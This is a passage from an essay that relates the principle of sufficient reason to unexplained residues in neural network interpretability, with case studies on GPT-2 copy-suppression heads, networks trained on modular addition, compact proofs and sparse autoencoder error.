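Spinoza may already have needed facts of this kind. Philosopher Fatema Amijee's encyclopedia entry *Principle of Sufficient Reason* considers how he could explain why existence belongs to the nature of a substance. The answer might just be that this is what a substance is.

If some autonomous facts are contingent, they block step 3 of van Inwagen's argument, because they are parts of C and there need be no reason for C as a whole. But if all of them are necessary, and grounds necessitate what they ground, then everything they ground is also necessary. Dasgupta's distinction is also easy to abuse, since a person who can't explain a fact could declare it autonomous. The label therefore needs support from something other than a failed search for an explanation, as Taylor requires for bruteness.

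Dasgupta's distinction has a rough parallel in neural networks, though he isn't writing about them. At the algorithmic level, "What does the bracket neuron contribute to closing brackets?" is apt for an answer, even if there turns out to be none, but "Why is it neuron number 5?" is not.

### A rule for inquiry

All these versions are factive, meaning that they are claims about how things are, so a single brute fact of the relevant sort would refute them. On a regulative reading, the PSR is instead a rule that investigators should keep searching when they meet a fact that seems to have no explanation.

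The best-known source of this reading is Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Kant argued that every event we can experience has a cause, but he limited this conclusion to things in space and time. He treated the larger demand for a complete series of reasons as a task. When we are given something that depends on a condition, we have to look for that condition, then for the condition on which it depends, and so on. Kant thought it was a mistake to infer from this that the whole series is already there to be found. Salomon Maimon, an early critic of Kant, likewise described complete explanation as a goal that science can approach but never reach. He took encouragement from astronomical facts that the medieval philosopher Maimonides had thought inexplicable and that Newton's system later explained.

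Émilie du Châtelet gave a more practical argument in her *Institutions de physique* (1740). She was sure that her room was as she had left it, because nobody had gone in. If things could happen without a reason, the furniture might have moved by itself. Weighing would be unreliable too, because scales could stay level for no reason even when the two balls on them had different weights. These examples show how much we rely on regularity, but they don't establish the general principle. To trust the scales, we need only believe that they seldom move or stay level for no reason, and this is compatible with brute facts elsewhere.

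Amijee (2022) argues that we are committed to the PSR by what she calls structural inquiry, the attempt to explain why a given fact holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, people engaged in this inquiry must assume the PSR until they discover that some fact is brute. Since such inquiry is valuable in itself and we can't rationally opt out of it, we can't opt out of the commitment either.

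Even if Amijee is right that investigators must make this assumption, it could still be false. It is also doubtful that they must assume so much. A woman searching the kitchen for her keys has to think that they might be there, but she doesn't have to be sure that they are, let alone that every lost object is in some kitchen. *Reasoning Without the Principle of Sufficient Reason* argues against a similar defence, which holds that our way of choosing between theories depends on the PSR. It concludes that this defence fails even if the PSR is restricted to contingent truths.

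The regulative PSR therefore allows a team that has spent six months on an unexplained component to keep looking. It doesn't allow the team to conclude that an explanation exists, so it doesn't support calling the component a provisional gap. It also doesn't make success more likely in the seventh month, or show that the team should spend that month on this component rather than start on another.

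The rule also needs an exception when a proof shows there is no explanation to find at a given level, as with the numbering of neurons. Amijee's version allows this, because the commitment lasts only until someone discovers a brute fact.

### The causes of a trained network

No philosopher discussed so far applies the PSR to neural networks, but a causal version of it clearly holds for their weights, because the code, the data, the random seed and the hardware's exact arithmetic together determine them. Every update during training is an event with a known type of cause. These inputs also necessitate the final weights, so the weights have even the strong kind of reason. Van Inwagen's argument doesn't undermine this, because the weights are necessary only given the inputs, and the programmer could have chosen a different seed.

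But a causal PSR doesn't help us decide what a residue is. Suppose nobody can explain two components of a network. One runs an algorithm that researchers haven't recognised yet, while the other's weights contain no algorithm. The same training run produced both, and their causal explanations have the same form. A causal PSR holds for a component with probability 1 whether or not it contains an undiscovered algorithm, so by Bayes' rule, learning that the PSR holds doesn't change the odds that the component contains one.

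Interpretability researchers want a reason that is at the algorithmic level, applies to many inputs, and is shorter than the weights it explains. The training history is at the wrong level because it describes how the weights arose, not the steps they now carry out. It also lacks the right kind of generality, because the only way to use it to find the network's answer on a new input is to repeat the training and run the resulting network.

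The training history is usually not shorter than the weights. For example, a model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each, trained on ten trillion tokens of about four bytes each, has 0.2 terabytes of weights and 40 terabytes of training text, so the history is two hundred times as long. For a small network that learns from data a short program can generate, the entire training recipe may fit on a page and be much shorter than the weights. Yet someone who read that page would still not know how the trained network works, so, as with the zip file that Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention, being short does not make it a good explanation.

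Even the unrestricted PSR, which covers every truth, doesn't guarantee that an algorithm shorter than the weights describes a given component. If there is no such algorithm, the principle implies only that there is a reason for its absence. Spinoza's version makes this explicit, since he asked for reasons why things don't exist as well as why they do. His principle is satisfied if there is no algorithm and the training history explains why none formed.

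These philosophers also did not expect reasons to be short or easy to find. Spinoza traced the existence of a single triangle to the whole order of nature, and Leibniz held that the analysis of a contingent truth never ends. Du Châtelet may have come closest to what researchers need, since some commentators read her as requiring that reasons be accessible to human beings, at least in principle. The code, the data and the seed would satisfy even this requirement, because anyone with access to them can inspect them.

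Dasgupta's version concerns what facts consist in, rather than what causes them. Grounding leads from a fact to more basic facts. If a model counts brackets, its weights and activations ground that fact. Researchers already have the weights and activations, and want to know whether these ground any algorithm. The principle that every fact has a ground doesn't answer that question. Leibniz's companion principle, that nothing is without effects, doesn't answer it either, because a component can affect the output without playing a part in any algorithm.

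A PSR that guaranteed a short description for every possible set of weights would be false, as we can show by counting. Suppose a component has 1,000 weights of 16 bits each. These 16,000 bits have 2^16,000 possible settings. Any fixed language written in bits has fewer than 2^15,981 descriptions that are at least 20 bits shorter than the weights, and each can describe at most one setting exactly. So fewer than one setting in 500,000 has an exact description that short.

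This doesn't show that any trained component lacks a short algorithmic description. Gradient descent doesn't choose settings at random, and an explanation may leave out details that hardly affect the output. But whether a trained component has such a description depends on the training and the data, and the PSR has no bearing on either.

The mathematician Leonhard Euler complained in the eighteenth century of the "wretched abuse" of the PSR, in part because some people inferred that a thing was impossible merely from not knowing what could cause it. It would be the same mistake to conclude that every component of a network has a use because there is no known cause for a network to develop a useless one. To infer on general grounds that a residue has an algorithmic explanation, researchers need a principle about networks in particular, such as the no-coincidence principle, which concerns only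 very surprising behaviour; without one, they have to examine the component.

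## Attention heads that lowered the right answer

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In 2022 researchers found that two of these heads made the right answer to a simple task less likely, but they could only guess why. A year later another team studied one of the two heads on ordinary web text instead of on that task, and explained most of what it does.

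### A circuit for one kind of sentence

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the model's performance by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's. Logits are the raw scores the model computes for each token before it turns them into probabilities. The difference was 3.56 on average. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John" (e^3.56 ≈ 35).

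To find the heads responsible, they introduced path patching, which measures how one head directly affects a later part of the network:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names ("When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to"), and record what every head outputs.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give the chosen head its output from the altered sentence and hold all the other heads at their original outputs. This blocks any effect that passes through another head.
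3. Record what now reaches the later part. If that part is another head, run the model once more with this input in place.
4. See how far the logit difference has moved.

A large drop means the path carries information the model needs for the task. Tracing such paths backwards from the output led to a circuit of 26 heads.

| Type of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | Register at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
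| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | 4 | Use that copy to detect the same repetition |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John", the subject |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Raise the logit of "Mary" if the name movers are missing |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |

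Most of this is a sensible algorithm that finds the repeated name, excludes it and outputs the other one. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) re-tested some of the connections with a different method and confirmed that the S-inhibition heads most strongly influence what the name movers look for.

### Two heads that pushed the wrong way

The negative name movers are heads 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head, both counted from zero). When Wang and colleagues patched their paths to the output, the logit difference rose. The heads attended to names much as the name movers did, but wrote the opposite.

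They speculated that the two heads help the model to hedge. The loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If p is 0.01 the loss is 4.6, and if p is 0.1 it is 2.3, so a model that is sometimes wrong can lower its loss by being less confident. But they didn't test this.

The usual scores did not show that these heads mattered. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the logit difference was 87% of the full model's, a shortfall of 0.46. A smaller circuit without negative or backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, so anyone who relied on that score alone would have left the puzzling heads out.

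A harder test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checks whether the two still behave alike. They did when the researchers removed heads at random or one type at a time. But a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal left the two 3.09 apart, almost as much as the original 3.56. These sets mixed several types of head, and nobody could say what they had in common.

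### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, looked at what head 10.7 does across OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web text that GPT-2 learned from. They picked out the places where removing the head hurt the model's predictions most. One of their examples is the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers "love", which makes "war" more probable. They call this copy suppression, and it has three steps:

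1. **Detection.** Earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text.
2. **Attention.** The head attends to that earlier occurrence.
3. **Suppression.** The head lowers the token's logit.

The same rule explains the anomaly. In the sentence about the store, the name movers predict "Mary", which occurs earlier in the text, so head 10.7 lowers it. Here the copied token is right, so lowering it makes the prediction worse, though not enough to change the model's top answer.

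The researchers sampled from the 5% of completions where the head had the most effect, and 80% of the sample met their criteria for all three steps. They also found the mechanism in the weights. Let x_i be the running total at position i. If we ignore some rescaling, the head attends from position i to position j in proportion to exp(x_iᵀ W_QK x_j), and adds W_OV x_j to position i in that proportion. W_QK and W_OV are fixed tables of weights, so we can work out what the head would do for every token in the vocabulary.

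Let u_s be the direction in the running total that raises the logit of token s, and let e_t be the model's early representation of token t. Then u_sᵀ W_OV e_t is the change in the logit of s when the head attends to t. If the head suppresses copies, this number should be very negative when s and t are the same token. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that the head lowered most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

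Similarly, u_sᵀ W_QK e_t measures how strongly a position where the model is predicting s attends to a position that holds t. For 95.7% of tokens, the strongest match was the token itself. The match was much weaker when the representation e_s replaced the prediction u_s, so the head responds to predictions and not just to repetitions. Without this comparison, the head might only have been matching similar vectors, since GPT-2 uses the same table to read tokens in and to score them at the end.

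The two papers differed mainly in their choice of text. On sentences about Mary and John, the negative heads don't help the model find the name, so there is no good answer to how they help. Someone who had studied only those sentences could have searched for years and concluded that the effect was brute. Wang's team already had a clue that the effect wasn't about names, since the negative heads also lowered the right token when the input was a repeated random sequence.

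A narrow task can easily make a useful head look harmful. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 improves predictions on average, but worsens them on almost as many tokens as it improves them. Most heads in the last three layers worsen predictions on more than a quarter of tokens.

### How much of the head is explained

To measure the share of head 10.7 that copy suppression explains, the researchers deleted everything else the head does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of these they kept only the part that lowers that same token. They then computed

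share explained = 1 − D(copy suppression kept) ÷ D(whole direct effect removed),

where D is the average KL divergence from the intact model. This is a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero if they are identical. The answer was 76.9%, rising to 88.1% on the 1% of tokens where the head matters most.

That figure depends a good deal on the measure. Copy suppression explains 82% of the head's average effect on the loss, but 45% if one counts the size of every change in loss regardless of direction. Versions of the same ablation also recovered more than half of the effect of many other heads, so part of the 76.9% isn't specific to copy suppression.

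The test is also lenient about attention. It keeps the head's actual attention to the tokens that pass the filter, so it doesn't explain when the head will act or how strongly. In a stricter test, the researchers recomputed the attention using only the model's prediction of each token, and recovered just 25%. They raised this to 61% by including related words and fitting two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary, but these fitted numbers only describe the head's behavior and don't explain it.

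Some of the remaining 23.1% looks like a looser version of the same mechanism. The head often lowers a related word, such as "prison" after "prisons", more than the earlier word itself. Its attention also depends on a part of the name movers' output that is unrelated to the predicted token, and nobody knows what that part represents. When the stricter test failed badly, the head was usually attending to a capitalised word, which suggests that the test missed some copy suppression, not that the head has a separate function. But the rest may not have a single explanation if this is one of the heads with several roles that Sharkey and colleagues describe. Later researchers have mostly worked on the circuit around the head and don't seem to have reduced the 23.1%.

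### Why removing heads changed so little

Wang's team had another surprise when they removed all three name movers, because the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads made up for the loss, which is an example of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define its size as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

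If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the network have compensated for the other 0.3.

Copy suppression accounts for some of this. Without the name movers, nothing predicts "Mary" as strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on this task to these two heads. Each head also compensates when the other is removed. Removing 11.10 alone from the circuit raised the logit difference from about 3.10 to 3.13, and removing 10.7 alone raised it to 3.27, but removing both raised it to 4.07. We would expect this from copy suppression, because once one head has lowered a token, the other has less to suppress.

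The backup name movers instead attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, so they attend to it more when the name movers are removed. They are also hard to find by ordinary ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads by how much removing each one mattered. A randomly chosen backup head outranked another randomly chosen head with a probability of only 0.60 in the intact model, compared with 0.94 after the name movers were removed.

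Wang's team suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, which switches off random activations during training and so might favour networks with backup components. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that self-repair of one name mover grew with further training on the task, and also suggested dropout as a possible cause. But McDougall's team found a weaker form of copy suppression in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for copy suppression.

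Rushing and Nanda noticed that the "backup" heads also move names in ordinary text, where nobody has removed anything, so there may be no dedicated backups to explain. They attributed perhaps 30% of self-repair to a normalisation step that rescales the running total and so amplifies whatever remains after an ablation. They thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism, since its size varied greatly from token to token.

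Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. Instead of deleting an important neuron, they turned its signal down gradually while the model judged whether statements were true. In their notation λ = 1 is the normal signal, 0 is neutral and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. The contribution E of a later component roughly followed a straight line,

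E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" and γ are constants for that component. Suppose that own is 0.5 and γ is −2. In the intact model the component contributes −1.5, so it opposes the right verdict. At λ = 0 it contributes 0.5. It seems to have come to the rescue, but it has followed the same rule all along.

The paper calls components with a negative γ counterweights. In the circuit for Mary and John, seven of the ten testable heads fitted such a line, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence that much of the apparent repair comes from opposition already present in the intact model. It is weaker evidence for a single mechanism, because three heads didn't fit and the paper acknowledges that other smooth curves might fit just as well as a straight line.

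If they are right, the network doesn't keep components in reserve, so researchers don't need to explain why it would. Researchers can close the gap by correcting the description of what happened.

### Why such heads form

McDougall and colleagues explained what head 10.7 does and much of how it does it, but not why training produced it. They offered three theories:

- **Overconfidence.** The head makes the model hedge, as Wang's team guessed. Removing its direct effect did turn the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, but this could be a side effect.
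- **Crude copying.** Early in training, the model learns that words tend to recur and copies them too readily, and the head develops to correct this.
- **Shared tables.** Because GPT-2 reads and scores tokens with the same table, it has a built-in tendency to repeat the current token, which the head counteracts. This can't be the whole story, because the Pythia models use separate tables and still have such heads.

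They proposed testing the second theory by checking when copying and suppression appear during training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) have since run a similar test on Pythia models. Early in training, the models tend to choose the repeated name, "John". At its lowest point, a model with 160 million weights chose correctly between the two names only 32% of the time. Heads that copy the repeated name partly caused this, and the finished model's main suppressing head did almost nothing at that stage. Transplanting that head's final weights into the early model immediately produced 35 to 68% of the total improvement, depending on the model's size.

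This order fits the theory that suppression develops to correct crude copying. However, the suppressing heads in this study lower the wrong name, so they help with the task and may have a different origin from head 10.7. The small networks in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) also complicate the theory, because their suppressing heads work in parallel with the copying heads and never receive their output, so they can't detect and correct a copying error as it happens. They seem instead to fine-tune the copying heads' effect, which is closer to the overconfidence theory.

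## A network trained on modular addition

A network that adds two numbers between 0 and 112 has only 12,769 possible inputs, each with exactly one right answer. Researchers can therefore check an explanation of the network against every input, which is impossible for a GPT-2 head. Such networks have become a standard test case for mechanistic explanation. The first detailed account of one left its MLP and some stray activity in its outputs unexplained.

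### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons to add two numbers modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 50 + 80 gives 17. The network soon memorised the 30% of pairs of numbers it was trained on, but it did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

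The network adds in the way a clock does, where 3 hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock because the hand has gone round. It turns each number into an angle and works in four steps:

1. **Inputs.** It represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b likewise. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. **Products.** The attention heads and the MLP combine these into cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
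3. **Comparison.** For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, because a+b−c is then 0 or 113, which is a whole number of turns.
4. **Sum.** The network adds up these cosines for several frequencies to get the logit of c.

This network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency wouldn't be enough. For 50 + 80 at frequency 14, the right answer, 17, scores exactly 1, but 25 scores 0.998, because 105 × 14/113 is 13.009 turns, almost a whole number. But at frequency 35, 25 scores −0.990. If all five frequencies count equally, the total is 5 for 17 and about 1.4 for 25.

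Sums of these five cosines account for 95% of the variance in the network's logits. The weights from the MLP to the logits also lie almost entirely in ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues removed those ten directions from the MLP's activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

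### Activity outside the key frequencies

The logits also contain weak waves at many other frequencies, which the algorithm doesn't account for. To find out whether these mattered, the researchers wrote the logits as a sum of waves in a and b, kept the 40 components for the five key frequencies, and set the other 12,729 to zero. The loss fell by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any one of the key frequencies instead made the loss much higher.

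Both losses are tiny. Even the higher one corresponds to a probability above 99.9999% for the right answer, so the ablation had little room to improve the predictions. It still raised that probability slightly, whereas removing useful waves should have lowered it. The stray waves' net effect was to make the right answer less probable, which is why they count as noise relative to the task.

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 also lowered the right answer's score on one task, but it turned out to be useful on other text. The stray waves can hardly be useful in the same way, because this network has no other task. They could still help with the pairs the network trained on, since the loss was averaged only over pairs it hadn't trained on.

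The remaining waves may be left over from memorisation, which would explain this, though the ablation doesn't test whether they are. Early in training, the network did well on its training pairs even without the key frequencies. Later, weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the weights a little at every step, removed most of the memorised solution. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports that, until then, "noise" from the memorised solution badly hampered the general algorithm. Calling the remaining waves noise therefore means only that they don't help with addition, and they could still have a pattern and come from an earlier stage of training.

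### A black box in the middle

The MLP was the other part left unexplained. Nanda and colleagues ran the network on all the pairs and measured the MLP's activations along each of the ten directions. A multiple of cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explained 93 to 98% of the variance in each. They fitted these formulas to the MLP's behaviour rather than deriving them from its weights. Neurons don't multiply their inputs together, so it isn't obvious how 512 of them produce the right products. The word "computes" in "the MLP computes cos(w(a+b))" was still a filler term. A year later, *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) noted that fully understanding how transformers do modular addition remained challenging, particularly in theory.

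By then it was also clear that similar networks could use a different algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. In some of them they fixed the attention so that it always drew equally on both numbers, which meant that the network couldn't use attention to multiply. Such a network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle:

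midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The MLP then doubles the angle from (a+b)/2 to a+b, and the logit of c becomes |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)). Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the Pizza and the one that Nanda's team found the Clock. When they kept only one circle of a fixed-attention network's input representations, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula 75%.

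The Pizza algorithm fails when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is at the centre and its direction can't be used to find their sum. With one circle, the network got only 32.8% of the pairs right, but with three it got 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

### Adding up rectangles

The MLP's angle-doubling was also something that researchers had observed by running every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how it happens. They studied a network with fixed attention that added modulo 59 and found the following:

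1. Each neuron works mainly at one frequency, so the neurons fall into groups.
2. In the group for frequency w, neuron i has an activation proportional to ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φᵢ)). ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero, and φᵢ is the neuron's phase, a fixed angle that shifts its wave.
3. The neuron's weight to answer c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φᵢ). The phase here is almost exactly twice the phase in step 2.
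4. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons' contributions is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with rectangles, one for each neuron. The phase gives the rectangle's position, and the product of the two waves gives its height.

With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral with an exact value:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), for φ from −π to π.

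Multiplying this by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which is the same for every neuron in a group, gives the Pizza formula. The method works because cutting off the negative half of a wave adds a component at twice the frequency. The doubled phases in the output weights pick out that component, and the other components cancel in the sum over neurons, whose phases are spread around the circle.

The approximation doesn't need many neurons. If a, b and c are all zero, the exact integral is 0.667, and twelve evenly spaced neurons would give 0.715. The trained network has 512 less evenly spaced neurons for four frequencies, and its error is between 3 and 5% of the size of the integral.

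Yip and colleagues also proved a limit on the error without running any inputs. The curve is never steeper than 2, so its height at any point can differ from a rectangle's height by at most twice the distance to that neuron's phase. Adding up these differences takes one pass through the neurons and gives a limit that holds for all inputs. Including the small error from phases that aren't exactly doubled, the limits were 48 to 70% for the four frequencies. These limits show that the explanation is better than assuming the MLP outputs nothing, which would give an error of 100%, but they are well above the true error.

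The researchers say that the margin is wide because they don't completely understand the numerical integration. When the rectangles overlap in one place and leave a gap next to it, the errors partly cancel, and the researchers didn't know how to calculate this effect without a lot of computation. The limits also leave out some of the network's smaller terms.

Most neurons in the same network also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, and this fainter pattern has a function too. Zhong and colleagues had seen doubled frequencies in their own network and judged them insignificant to its predictions. But Yip and colleagues found that the complete logits fitted the Clock formula (98% of variance) better than the Pizza formula (86%), even though the network was thought to use the Pizza algorithm. The doubled frequencies explain this because they add a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c)),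 which favours the right answer exactly when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle and the Pizza algorithm fails. The stray waves in Nanda's network were also weak, but they made its predictions worse, so a component's size doesn't tell us whether it is noise.

The MLP was thus a provisional gap, and it has mostly closed for this type of network. The same pattern appeared in most of the 151 networks the team trained from different random seeds. Nanda's network differs slightly in that its attention varies with the input, so the derivation doesn't carry over to it directly.

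*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. In the exact form, several numbers from 0 to 14 leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, and several leave remainder 3 when divided by 5, but only 8 does both. The number 113 is prime, so it can't be split into smaller factors as 15 can, but frequency 14 narrows down the answer in a similar way. For 50 + 80 it gives high scores to 9, 17, 25 and other numbers about 8 apart. Each of the other frequencies gives high scores to a different set of numbers, and only 17 scores highly at every frequency.

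The paper finds that this template fits every architecture tested. If so, the Clock and the Pizza are less like rivals than they seemed. But this doesn't change the conclusion about either residue, because we can't infer from a shared template how accurately a particular MLP carries it out or what the stray waves are.

### Shorter proofs

Yip's team judges an explanation by what it helps to prove, an idea they took from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The networks in that earlier paper have one attention head and no MLP, and they output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the number one below it, and copies what it attends to.

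A compact proof combines a short program with a mathematical argument. The program reads a network's weights and calculates a number, and the argument shows that the network's true accuracy can't be lower than that number. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations that the program needs. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. Four of them show the trade-off, with operations rounded and accuracy averaged over the networks:

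| Strategy | What it relies on | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Running all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The network's separate paths, which let a few simple inputs stand for the rest | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also, that attention rises with the size of the number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Quadratic attention | Also, a rough bound on the errors in that description of attention | 2 million | 31.6% |

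(The last strategy saves little here, but its treatment of attention would save more in a larger network.)

Someone who doesn't know how a network works inside has to run it on every input. Each thing they learn about how it works makes some of that work unnecessary. Gaps in understanding also seem to keep proofs long. The researchers couldn't shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, and they think this is partly because they don't understand how the weights do it. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that matched the description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to test any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity together.

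### Small noise with a large bound

The guarantees fall as the proofs get shorter because the explanation is only approximately true. Multiplying four tables of weights gives the attention scores. One pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores, is about 620 times as strong as the next. After the researchers removed the main patterns from each table, what remained looked like random noise.

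This noise does little harm. In the network the researchers examined most closely, it changed the difference between two scores by at most 1.85, while the scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7 on the same scale. But confirming the 1.85 figure requires multiplying the tables together, which a short proof is meant to avoid. When the researchers bounded the noise without doing this, their best method gave a limit of 5.67, one that needed much less computation gave 97, and a crude one gave 2,732.

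The bounds that take little compute are so high because a proof has to allow for the worst case. Here, each number in a product of two tables is a sum of 32 terms. If the terms are +1 or −1 at random, they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about 5.7 (√32), but in the worst case it is 32. Multiplying four tables involves three rounds of such sums, which raises the typical result to about 180 and the worst case to 32,768. A larger network has more rounds, so the gap is even wider.

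Multiplying the tables and checking the result proves that the noise is harmless, so the lack of a short proof does not by itself make the noise brute. But this longer proof, like the arithmetic that gives a neuron the value 0.73, establishes the fact without providing much understanding.

A better explanation is statistical: random errors mostly cancel, so almost any tables with entries of this size would do about as little harm. This explanation is short and easy to understand, but it isn't a proof, because these particular tables could have been among the rare ones whose errors add up. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that funded the work on compact proofs, considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that a lack of structure is hard to prove even in mathematics.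 For instance, treating the digits of π as random suggests that one in ten is a 0, but nobody has proved it.

ARC proposes starting with an estimate that assumes no structure, then revising it when someone points some out. It judges such explanations by "surprise accounting", which counts how much they leave to chance. For the network that finds the largest number, such an estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. This suggests that much of the looseness in the proven bounds came from requiring a proof rather than from not understanding the mechanism. Gross and colleagues themselves suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of the typical case.

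Why the noise has its particular values is a separate question. If researchers could replace it with other random numbers and the network worked just as well, the values would be relatively brute, like the numbering of neurons, and the result would be the positive evidence Taylor asks for.

Gross and colleagues ran a similar test. They filled the leftover tables with random numbers of the same general size and recalculated the largest effect on the difference between two scores. It averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The real value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations above that average, so the noise must contain some structure. The researchers noticed that the errors are bigger for larger numbers, and they plausibly suggest that this is because when the largest of the four numbers is high, the second largest is usually further below it. An error in the scores is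 then less likely to change the answer, so training does less to remove it.

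## What sparse autoencoders leave out

A network that finds the largest of four numbers is small enough for researchers to check that its noise does little harm. They can't check a large language model this way, so they often describe its activations with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE reproduces most of an activation, but the part it misses affects the model's output. Larger SAEs recover some of what smaller ones miss, so part of the error is a provisional gap. The rest may come from the method rather than the model, and perhaps every method leaves something out.

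### A few features and an error

An SAE is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. If x is the running total at one position in the text, then

x = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ + e.

Each d is the direction of a feature, each a is the strength of that feature on this token, b is a constant, and e is the error. Nearly all the strengths are zero. One of the SAEs that Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) has 16,000 features for a layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B model and uses about 60 of them on an average token.

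The SAE finds the strengths by multiplying x by a table of weights and setting the small results to zero. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest results, while a JumpReLU SAE keeps every result that exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the table and the directions to reduce the error while keeping few features active.

Removing the error would be easy without the limit on active features. An activation of 3,000 numbers can be written exactly as a sum of 3,000 directions, one for each number, but that description only repeats the activation. The size of the error therefore depends partly on how short a description researchers want.

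Researchers measure the error by the share of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained, and by how much the model's loss rises when the reconstruction, x − e, replaces x. An error can be small by one measure and large by the other, because later layers may depend heavily on a small part of x and hardly use a larger part.

### Features too rare to find

By mid-2024, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had trained an SAE with 13 million features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argued that this was still far too few. The SAE had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, a complete set would need at least a hundred times as many features. Most would rarely be active, and Olah thought the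 rarest might be effectively impossible to find without a major advance. He compared them to dark matter, which astronomers can't observe directly but know from its influence.

If Olah is right, these missing features are a provisional gap, because they would help explain the model in the same way as the features already found, and the obstacle is the computation needed to find them. But his estimate assumes that Claude has a separate feature for each coffee shop. If Claude instead represents a shop by combining features for coffee, a street and a neighbourhood, a complete list would be much shorter.

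Leo Gao and colleagues found that as they made SAEs larger, the error fell along a curve of roughly the form c + A·m^(−α), where m is the number of features and c, A and α are constants. If that curve continues, the error will never fall below c, however many features are added. They speculated that activations contain a component, such as random noise, that isn't a sum of a few features.

### Predictable and unpredictable error

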